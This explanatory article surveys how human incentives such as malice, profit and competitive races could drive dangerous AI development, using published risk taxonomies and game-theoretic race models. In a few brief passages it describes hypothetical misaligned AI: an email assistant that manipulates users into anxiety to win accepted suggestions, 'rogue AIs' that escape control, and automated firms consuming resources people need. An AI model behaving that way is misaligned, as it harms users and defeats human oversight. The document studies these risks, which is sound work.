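# How human incentives could drive dangerous development and use of AI

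## What does it mean to say that the danger lies in human incentives?

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) deals with harms on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Definitions vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" only for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Many researchers study what an AI system might do against its makers' wishes. Others start with the makers and the customers, generals and ministers around them. These researchers mainly argue that people and institutions may build, speed up or use dangerous AI because they have reasons to, even when they can see the danger.

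An incentive here is anything that makes an option attractive to the person choosing it, such as money, a promotion, a military advantage, revenge, or the fear of coming second. A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. The claim about incentives covers three threat models that are easy to confuse because in each of them a person makes the choice that leads to harm.

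### Three forms of the claim

In the simplest case, someone wants to cause harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and injured 5,800. The worry is that such a group could do far more damage with an expert AI assistant.

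Other people don't want to cause harm but accept a risk to others for private gain. For example, a landlord who knows that a boiler leaks carbon monoxide might put off the repair to save money, while the tenants keep breathing the gas. Economists use the word externality for a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the one who decides. A well-known example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. In the usual telling, which Grey and Segerie follow, Ford worked out that lawsuits would cost less than a recall and went on making the car.

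The remaining form is odder because the person taking the risk would rather not take it. A tired lorry driver wants to sleep, but the other drivers on the route don't stop, and the client gives the next job to whoever arrives first. So the driver keeps going. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a military version with invented numbers. A general believes that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, possibly causing extinction, and that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. A general who regards defeat as the end of the nation may accept the 10 percent risk. The general on the other side reasons the same way, and both countries end up in more danger than if neither had automated. Game theorists have built formal models of situations like this.

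We can tell the landlord from the driver by how each would respond to a common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every competitor at once. The driver would benefit from a law that made all drivers rest, while a law on boilers would only cost the landlord money. But greed and fear of competitors can be hard to tell apart from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues also tell the Pinto story, but they emphasize competition. Imports were taking a growing share of the American market, and Ford planned to design and build the car in only 25 months. Either motive could have produced the same fuel tank, and a company that acts out of greed has good reason to claim it acted out of fear.

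### Basic terms

Misuse means that a person or group uses AI to cause harm on purpose, as when a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's relative to get money. An accident is unintended harm from an AI system, such as a collision after a self-driving car misreads the road.

Misalignment is a narrower problem, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with a fictional email assistant. Its makers train it to suggest replies that users will choose to send. Users accept more suggestions when the assistant makes them nervous about giving offence, so it gives more and more such advice. After some years, a large part of the population has become anxious and distrustful, which nobody at the company intended. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss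 of control, but it doesn't have to, because people may notice the fault and retrain the system or switch it off.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what systems can do. It sets no threshold for model size or computing power, because the boundary moves as the technology does. Commentators often describe these companies as racing, meaning that arriving first brings an advantage, so each company gains by moving faster than the others. The danger in a race is a structural risk, which comes from the situation actors are in rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault.

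### How researchers came to sort the causes

In the late 2010s, people who wrote about AI risk mostly sorted it into accidents and misuse. The idea of structural risk grew out of dissatisfaction with this division. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They drew a comparison with the First World War. On one much-debated reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped to widen the war by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and all at once, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

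Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk is structural by imagining that one of the people involved were kinder or more competent, and asking whether the risk would fall by much. If it would, a remedy aimed at that person makes sense. If the risk would stay about the same, the situation needs to change instead. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

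They saw the influence running both ways. AI can alter the situation. For example, if better data analysis let one state track another's hidden missile submarines, the second state might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI weapon ever fired. The situation can also shape AI. Their main example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. One crash doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that career and market pressures can affect engineering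 decisions in ways that an investigation of the software alone would miss.

The difficulty is greater between states because no world authority can impose a common rule. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

In the comments on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticised the word "structural". He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter placed negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse, which is roughly where the landlord belongs. Shah's point seems fair as far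 as it goes. Pressure explains why the Uber engineers disabled a brake, but they are still responsible for disabling it.

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues divided the risks into four categories. Malicious use covers intentional harm, and "AI race" covers military and commercial competition. Organisational risks are accidents that come from complex systems and poor safety culture, and they cite Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as examples. Rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control because the systems are more intelligent than they are. This scheme made structure a category of its own and split the older category of accidents into organisational risks and rogue AIs.

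Unlike Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they also ranked the dangers. They think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that nations and companies could not agree to stop racing. They support this mostly with reasoning and analogy. Their industrial cases include the Pinto, the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. These events were terrible, but far smaller than an existential catastrophe. Bhopal also doesn't fit the idea of a race well, since they describe a company that neglected maintenance and training to save money as its profits fell.

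In the same year, Critch and Russell sorted the harms that AI could cause to a whole society by who is accountable for them. They used a fault tree, a method from safety engineering that starts from a failure and divides its possible causes until every case is covered. They first ask whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the technology. If not, they call the cause diffusion of responsibility. If there is such a group, its members may have misjudged the technology. The effect was bigger than expected if they did not foresee a major effect on society, and worse than expected if they foresaw a major effect but not a substantial risk. Creators who foresaw the harm but did not intend it fall under "willful indifference". Those who intended it are either criminals or states, which brings the total to six types.

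Asking separately what the creators expected and what they intended is useful because "nobody intended it" is true both of an honest mistake and of a side effect that a company knew about and tolerated. Critch and Russell illustrate the second case with an invented company whose automated testing reveals that it can win users by getting them to cause one another problems that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but there never seems to be a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor can't make sense of the testing system and finds no fault.

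Their real example of diffusion of responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. They also tell a longer story about the future, in which companies hand their management to software one after another because those that keep humans in charge fall behind. In the end, although no single firm chose this outcome, a web of automated firms trades mostly with itself and uses up resources that people need to live.

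The three forms of the incentive claim fit into these schemes unevenly:

| Who takes the decision | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants the harm | Misuse | Malicious use | Criminal or state weaponization |
| Someone who accepts a risk to others for gain | Misuse in a broad sense, or structure | AI race or organisational risks | Willful indifference |
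| Someone who would prefer caution but has rivals | Structure | AI race | Willful indifference for one company; diffusion of responsibility for an industry |

The bottom right cell is a problem because it groups together two different kinds of developer. A developer that dreads the risk but races anyway gives the same answer to every question in the tree as one that doesn't care about the risk. But the first would welcome a rule that applied to all developers, while the second would find it a nuisance.

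All three schemes are now historical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses competition separately, as one of the obstacles to managing them. Grey and Segerie call race dynamics and corporate indifference "risk amplifiers", which make every other kind of risk more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise observe that competitive pressure often acts indirectly, for example by affecting how long an evaluation lasts or when a system is released. If this is right, incentives and misalignment can both contribute to the same disaster. For example, a company might release a misaligned system early because a competitor was close behind.

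### What would have to be shown

Competition can reward haste, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Even a developer without rivals faces cost pressure. Making a system safer takes time or money or reduces performance, which researchers call the safety tax, and the developer bears this burden while much of the benefit goes to other people. Weak oversight leaves both pressures unchecked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers know what problems arose during training and how their models did on internal tests, but outsiders often don't. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

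None of this yet amounts to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step in a causal chain needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. The incentive claim has four steps.

The danger requires people who have both the motives and the means to act on them. Many people are spiteful, but presumably far fewer of them also have access to a powerful model and a laboratory.

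The motives also have to change decisions. A company under competitive pressure may resist it, or may have wanted to do the same thing anyway, so showing that the pressure mattered requires comparing what the company does under it with what it does when no rival is close. The Uber case is unusually clear because the engineers' reasons became public. For someone who already wants to do harm, the comparison is between what they can do with AI and what they can do without it.

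Then the changed decisions have to raise the risk of catastrophe, not just of ordinary damage. A model released a month early may hurt nobody. Even after a severe disaster, people may be able to intervene and recover, so anyone who argues that the outcome would be extinction has to explain why people could not do so.

Finally, incentives lead to danger only if existing checks fail. Drug companies compete fiercely and gain a great deal from reaching the market first, yet Grey and Segerie note that these companies rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators must approve each drug and a harmful one brings lawsuits and a ruined reputation. But these checks can fail. Regulators approved the painkiller OxyContin, which Grey and Segerie also give as an example of corporate indifference because its maker kept marketing it aggressively after learning of the addiction risk.

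## Why would a developer that fears catastrophe cut safety to win?

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such as a lorry driver's decision to keep going because the other drivers do, or a general's decision to automate weapons because the enemy might. Its models leave out much about real companies and governments, but they show which assumptions have to hold for fear of a catastrophe to restrain a competitor.

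### When mutual caution is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, presents one of the simplest models. In the model, two countries try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. The algebra would be the same for two companies. Each side either develops at a baseline pace or accelerates by taking resources away from reducing risk, and neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own.

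The side that arrives first gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the cautious side's chance falls to x, less than half. If either side accelerates, both lose an amount c, which stands for the catastrophic risk from a hastily built system.

As an invented example, let A be 100, B be 20, x be one quarter and the shared cost be 10. Each cell gives the payoff of the side choosing the row, followed by the rival's.

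| Shared cost of 10 | Rival stays cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay cautious | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Accelerate | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Each side gets more by accelerating, whatever its rival does: 70 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates. So both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game devised in 1950 by the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. Now suppose the shared cost is 30.

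| Shared cost of 30 | Rival stays cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay cautious | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| Accelerate | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If both sides are cautious, a side that switches to accelerating now gets 50 instead of 60, so neither wants to. Mutual caution has therefore become a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Mutual acceleration is still one too, because a side that switches to caution while its rival accelerates gets 10 instead of 30. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Both sides want the same outcome, but it is hard for each to be confident that the other will choose it.

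Against a cautious rival (the left-hand column), accelerating raises a side's chance of the larger payoff by 0.5 − x, so the side gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. Mutual caution is stable when c is larger than this gain, which is 20 in the example. Against a rival that accelerates (the right-hand column), the size of c makes no difference, because the rival has already exposed everyone to that loss. Accelerating in response gains 20 whether c is 30 or 3,000.

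Real developers face this choice repeatedly, which makes caution easier to sustain. Abraham and colleagues also considered a version with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Say the chance is 10 percent a round, and each side has promised that if the other ever accelerates, it will accelerate permanently from the next round on. A side that cheats then gets only a one-round head start, which matters only if AGI arrives in that round. If profits in the meantime don't depend on the pace, the cost needed to keep both sides cautious is 2 instead of 20 under their formula. This would fail if both sides knew which round was last, because nobody could punish cheating in that round, and so neither side would have reason to trust the other in the round before it.

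The promise to respond does little to deter cheating that would go unnoticed, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification, or ways for each country to check what the other is doing. They also acknowledge their simplifying assumptions, which are that both countries agree about the size of every payoff, exactly one of them builds AGI, and one hasty country creates as much risk as two. The last assumption matters most for the right-hand column, because if two hasty countries were more dangerous than one, staying cautious would reduce the risk somewhat even against a rival that had already accelerated.

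### How much safety a leader gives up

The countries in the RAND model are either careful or hasty. An older model, which most later work on AI races refers to, lets competitors choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

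Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the strongest team leads the second by Δ. A lead of 0.3 means that the second team can overtake only by setting its safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader picks a safety level s, the second team can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) on average, since the leader succeeds with probability s. Or it can drop its own safety level to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. Undercutting pays when

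s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader is sure of winning only if it keeps safety at or below Δ/e. Going lower would only make its own system more likely to fail. The leader therefore chooses s = min(1, Δ/e), the smaller of complete safety and Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, a leader who chose a safety level of 0.8 would lose the race, because the second team would get 0.4 by accepting defeat and about 0.5 by undercutting. At a safety level of 0.6, the second team would get 0.3 either way and gains nothing by undercutting, so the leader chooses that level and runs a 40 percent risk of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader can go no higher than 0.3 without being undercut, and the risk is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.3, the leader can choose complete safety, with no risk of disaster.

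Armstrong and colleagues' model includes fear of catastrophe implicitly, in how it measures enmity. Enmity is how much worse a rival's success is than one's own, divided by how much worse a disaster is than one's own success. If a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0, its enmity is 0.5. If the same team comes to value a disaster at −400, a rival's success is still 50 worse than its own, but a disaster is 500 worse, so its enmity falls to 0.1. With a lead of 0.3, the team would now be completely safe.

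The leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is thin. If both teams consider disaster ten times as bad as losing (an enmity of 0.1) and the lead is only 0.05, the leader's safety level is 0.5, which means it accepts even odds of a disaster. Under the formula, teams that are exactly level take no precautions if they have any enmity at all.

Two evenly matched teams seem unlikely to knowingly build something certain to fail. The extreme result comes from assuming that the tiniest cut in safety is sure to win the race, which requires each team to know exactly how capable the other is. Armstrong and colleagues also modeled teams that know less. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum, where a high maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero when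 no team knows any capability, including its own, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when both teams know both.

"Racing to the Precipice" calls it "surprising" that knowing more increases the danger. A team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety that an ignorant team lacks. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. More teams usually increase the danger too. With five teams instead of two, the three risks in the example become 60, 67 and 67 percent. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

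A race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when the two are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety as a gamble, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Holding a rival back could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the two are and how far behind the rival is.

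### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

In both of these models, the threat of a large enough catastrophe can make competitors careful, at least under some conditions. The finance scholar David Tan argues that it can't once a race is under way. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised 2026) considers two competitors who can each deploy AGI and must decide whether to go first.

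Suppose deployment leads to catastrophe with probability 0.4, whoever deploys, and the catastrophe harms both sides equally. With probability 0.6 the system works, and the first mover takes a prize worth 100 while the other gets nothing. Tan also subtracts the cost of investment from the first mover's payoff, which this example omits to make the pattern easier to see.

| Loss to each side in a catastrophe | Expected payoff of going first | Expected payoff if the rival goes first | Advantage of going first |
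|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −60 | −120 | 60 |
| 3,000 | −1,140 | −1,200 | 60 |

Going first is always worth 60 more, which is 0.6 times the prize. The expected loss appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect" and contrasts it with nuclear deterrence. A state that holds back from a first nuclear strike can expect to survive, so the harm of a nuclear war counts only against striking. Holding back from deploying AGI does not protect a developer if the rival then deploys it.

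Going first still has a negative expected payoff in both rows. With a loss of 300, deployment would be worthwhile in itself only if the prize were above 200, yet the competitors deploy for a much smaller one. Tan calls the range of prizes that trigger deployment without justifying it the "suicide region". With a loss of 3,000, the region extends up to 2,000. It grows because a larger loss raises the prize needed to justify deployment but doesn't make anyone keener to deploy, since the prize that triggers deployment stays the same.

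Greater danger can make a developer more eager to win if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. For example, a developer might think its own system would be safe with probability 0.7 and the rival's with probability 0.6. If a catastrophe would cost 300, going first is worth 100 more than letting the rival go first. If it would cost 3,000, going first is worth 370 more. The developer that most fears catastrophe may therefore have the strongest motive to race. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, but at most one can be right. The calculation also holds only if the developer's system would still be safer after the rushing needed to win.

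The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not a competitor holds back. Suppose instead that both sides could wait, and that the extra research would cut the probability from 0.4 to 0.1. If each has an even chance of the prize after waiting, joint restraint is worth 45 minus a tenth of the loss. Breaking the agreement and deploying at once is worth 60 minus four tenths of the loss. Cheating therefore gains 15 but adds three tenths of the loss, so restraint is better whenever the loss is above 50. With a loss of 300, restraint is worth 15 and cheating is worth −60.

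This is also why Tan and the RAND researchers reach different conclusions. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, when each side can still decide whether to cooperate, while Tan's model assumes by default that the rival accelerates. The right-hand column of the RAND tables supports this, because once the rival has accelerated, the shared cost is the same in both rows and drops out of the comparison, as in Tan's model. The two models therefore agree about how to treat a rival who will race regardless. Neither establishes whether the rival would stop if others stopped, which can't be determined by algebra.

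Tan's assumption seems too strong to hold in general. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research, but the calculation compares going first and going second at the same moment, so a competitor that waits gains no time. If its rival needed another year to be ready, waiting would allow a useful year of safety research. Tan accepts this in one case, when reliable monitoring shows that a rival is still far from ready to deploy. The leader can then ignore the race for a while and weigh the prize against the full risk. But monitoring could also make the end of a race more dangerous, since a competitor that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to release an unsafe system first.

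This disagreement affects what to expect after a "warning shot", a serious AI disaster that people survive. Some researchers hope that one would make competitors more cautious. Tan predicts that it would change little by itself, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of a loss that cancels out. He also thinks it might lead developers who believe they are the safe ones to speed up. In the RAND model, by contrast, a disaster that raised the perceived cost from 10 to 30 would turn the first table into the second. Both sides would then be willing to slow down together, but they would still need some way to trust each other.

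*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms can react to each other by changing speed at any time, anywhere from a full pause to the maximum. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI does at maximum speed. While the most advanced AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that pauses gives safety research time to catch up, provided that its rival doesn't press ahead.

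Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on how likely the disaster is. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. In between, the firms may either race or slow down together, and both would prefer to slow down. One of their numerical examples shows how firms can get stuck racing. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.345 if it races, so it races. Two firms that are level and slow down together would earn 0.40 each. Fudenberg and Koh vary the likelihood of the disaster but not its size, and they count only the firms' lost profits, but their model supports the same point, that danger makes competitors hold back to the extent that holding back reduces it.

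They also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. The longer a firm can develop a stronger model in secret, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. In the middle range of risk, joint restraint survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. Information helps here because firms can respond to each other, so they can use it to enforce an agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, knowing more is usually dangerous because teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so they learn only how close the race is.

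*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) revises the older model so that a catastrophe can be worse than losing to the rival. Two states each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both race if they think a catastrophe would be mild enough, and both pause, whatever the other does, if they think it would be severe enough. For some levels of severity in between, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause. The paper also finds a case in which the leading state pauses while the one behind races, hoping to overtake. The pressure to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. The 15 percent figure, which is based on surveys of AI researchers, is open to dispute, but the model shows that the more cautious competitor need not be the one that is losing.

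### Changing the payoffs

Since Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail, the paper's two remedies change the payoffs instead, one by making it more expensive to deploy first and the other by making it less rewarding. Which deserves priority depends on whether developers hurry mainly to win the prize or because others bear much of the risk. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

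The first remedy is private liability. A regulator would require a developer to deposit a large sum before deploying AGI, and the developer would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The payment has to come beforehand because after a true catastrophe there might be nobody left to sue or collect. Since this loss falls only on the side that goes first, it doesn't cancel. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, Tan's formula implies that a deposit of 150 would eliminate the advantage of 60.

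Removing the suicide region altogether would take a far larger deposit. To make a developer wait until deployment is worthwhile for both competitors taken together, the deposit must be twice the loss each side would suffer, or 600 if that loss is 300. Tan doubles the loss because both sides would suffer it. Tan concedes that no company or government could pay if the loss is global ruin. Tan therefore thinks liability would work best for severe disasters that people survive, and argues that even a smaller deposit would discourage some unsafe deployment.

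The exact figures don't mean much, partly because the formula and the proposal don't fully match. In the formula, a developer loses the deposit only if a catastrophe happens, whereas under the proposal anyone who deployed without a certificate would lose it. A guaranteed penalty could be smaller, and 60 would be enough in the example. More basically, the proposal requires someone who can tell whether a system is safe and someone with authority over every competitor, and that authority is hard to establish when the competitors are states. Tan points out that a developer may rationally give up the deposit if winning brings complete dominance.

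The second remedy is to share the prize. If the loser receives a quarter of it, the advantage of going first in the example falls from 60 to 30, and if the loser receives half, the advantage disappears. The share needed to close the suicide region approaches half as the expected loss grows relative to the cost of investment. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an existing proposal under which developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely high profits from AI.

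Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, had already tested this idea in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with donations going to good causes instead of directly to the losers. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, as before, the leader runs a 40 percent risk of disaster without a pledge. Suppose the firms consider giving the whole prize away slightly better than a rival's success, and place it 40 percent of the way from winning to disaster. By the formulas of Bova and colleagues, a pledge of about 53 percent of the prize is then enough for complete safety. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.6 to about 0.79, because removing the 40 percent risk of disaster more than makes up for the donation.

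So self-interested firms could have a reason to sign, and Bova and colleagues found that this reason usually gets stronger as the race gets more dangerous. But each firm would like its rivals to sign while it keeps its own profits, so Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined. They also assume that the parties can divide the prize, which is plausible for money and perhaps for market share, but harder to imagine for a decisive military advantage.

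A promise to share must also be enforceable after one developer wins. Bova and colleagues note that a firm with a windfall of this size might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. This is an especially serious problem for Tan's argument, in which competitors race because the winner will dominate everyone else. A winner that dominant could also refuse to share.

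## How much of the danger comes from competition, and would fewer rivals be safer?

A developer with no rivals would still have reasons to hurry. Its investors want a return, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe own no part of the company. So competition can't explain all of this haste, and removing competitors might not end it. Several economic models help separate the effects of competition from those of other causes.

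### Dividing one budget between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call "doom" but slows the firm down.

Suppose an industry has a fixed amount of computing power. If ten firms share it instead of two, they use more of it to develop AGI quickly. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

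Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well race and hope to win. This reasoning is similar to that behind Tan's "suicide region", but here the number of competitors determines whether firms end up in such a region.

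The critical number also matters for proposals to limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has room to spend on both speed and safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but would make it safer only in a crowded industry and riskier in one with few firms. A regulator would need to know whether the number of firms was above the critical number, which is hard to tell when nobody can measure the prize or the risk well.

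Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can each help under some conditions. Dziuda suggests combining policies, so that a government limits the number of competitors and then supports those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a case for a public AGI project. Although it would add a competitor, a project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

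The model may also explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. According to Bueno de Mesquita, they may want limits that apply to every company because these would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

### Separating the prize from the shared risk

Gan tries to measure how much competition adds to the danger. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, so each developer chooses only how to split the rest between capability research and customers.

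Some of the danger comes from using a powerful model and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both. A slower developer reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months exposed to the models it already has. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, so delay usually reduces the total risk.

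The "value of a month" is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period. This value falls as developers slow down. They stop slowing down when another month of delay is no longer worth what they lose by waiting, and that loss depends on who is deciding.

First, suppose a rule sets the same pace for all three developers, chosen to make them as well off as possible as a group. A month's delay reduces the value of their income to them by 0.25 percent, because they value later income less than earlier income. The rule therefore slows them down until another month's delay would reduce the hazard by only 0.25 percent.

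If each developer chooses its own pace, it counts only its own loss from a catastrophe. But a catastrophe at any of the three would destroy all three businesses, so each developer ignores two thirds of the total loss, which is an externality. For delay to be worthwhile, a month's delay then has to reduce the hazard by 0.75 percent, three times as much as before.

The final addition is a prize for commercial leadership, worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of one third. Delay now lowers a developer's chance of winning, so the required reduction in hazard rises to about 8.3 percent a month. The three developers together gain nothing from hurrying, since one of them gets the prize at any pace.

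| What drives the developers | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and shared risk (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Shared risk only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

In the second row, each developer counts all the hazard its own research adds. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the paper gives the other figures directly.

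The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 69 percentage points. Gan removes one cause at a time to find the contest's share of that reduction. Removing the prize first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction. If developers must first account for the full hazard, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

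The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm it does to the industry finds every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as attractive. With only one of the causes, development is far slower than with both.

In this model, a sole developer would choose the same pace as the common rule, since it would have no rivals to beat and would bear the industry's whole loss. But the model counts a catastrophe only as the end of the companies' value, so neither the sole developer nor the rule accounts for harm to anyone else. A monopolist could therefore still take too much risk with other people's safety.

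### How far to trust the percentages

Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies are judgments, not measurements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. This attributes to the prize any hurry that impatience and shared risk can't explain. Real developers might hurry for a reason the model leaves out, such as believing that the danger is much smaller than 75 percent.

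The answer changes a lot if racing is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of that reduction if it is done first and 20 percent if it is done second, an average of 44 percent. Below a risk of about 11.8 percent, the calibration fails because impatience and shared risk alone are enough to push developers past the assumed pace. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not specifically about a takeoff at full speed, which should be riskier. Still, a developer that put the risk of its own race at 5 to 10 percent would hurry even without a prize.

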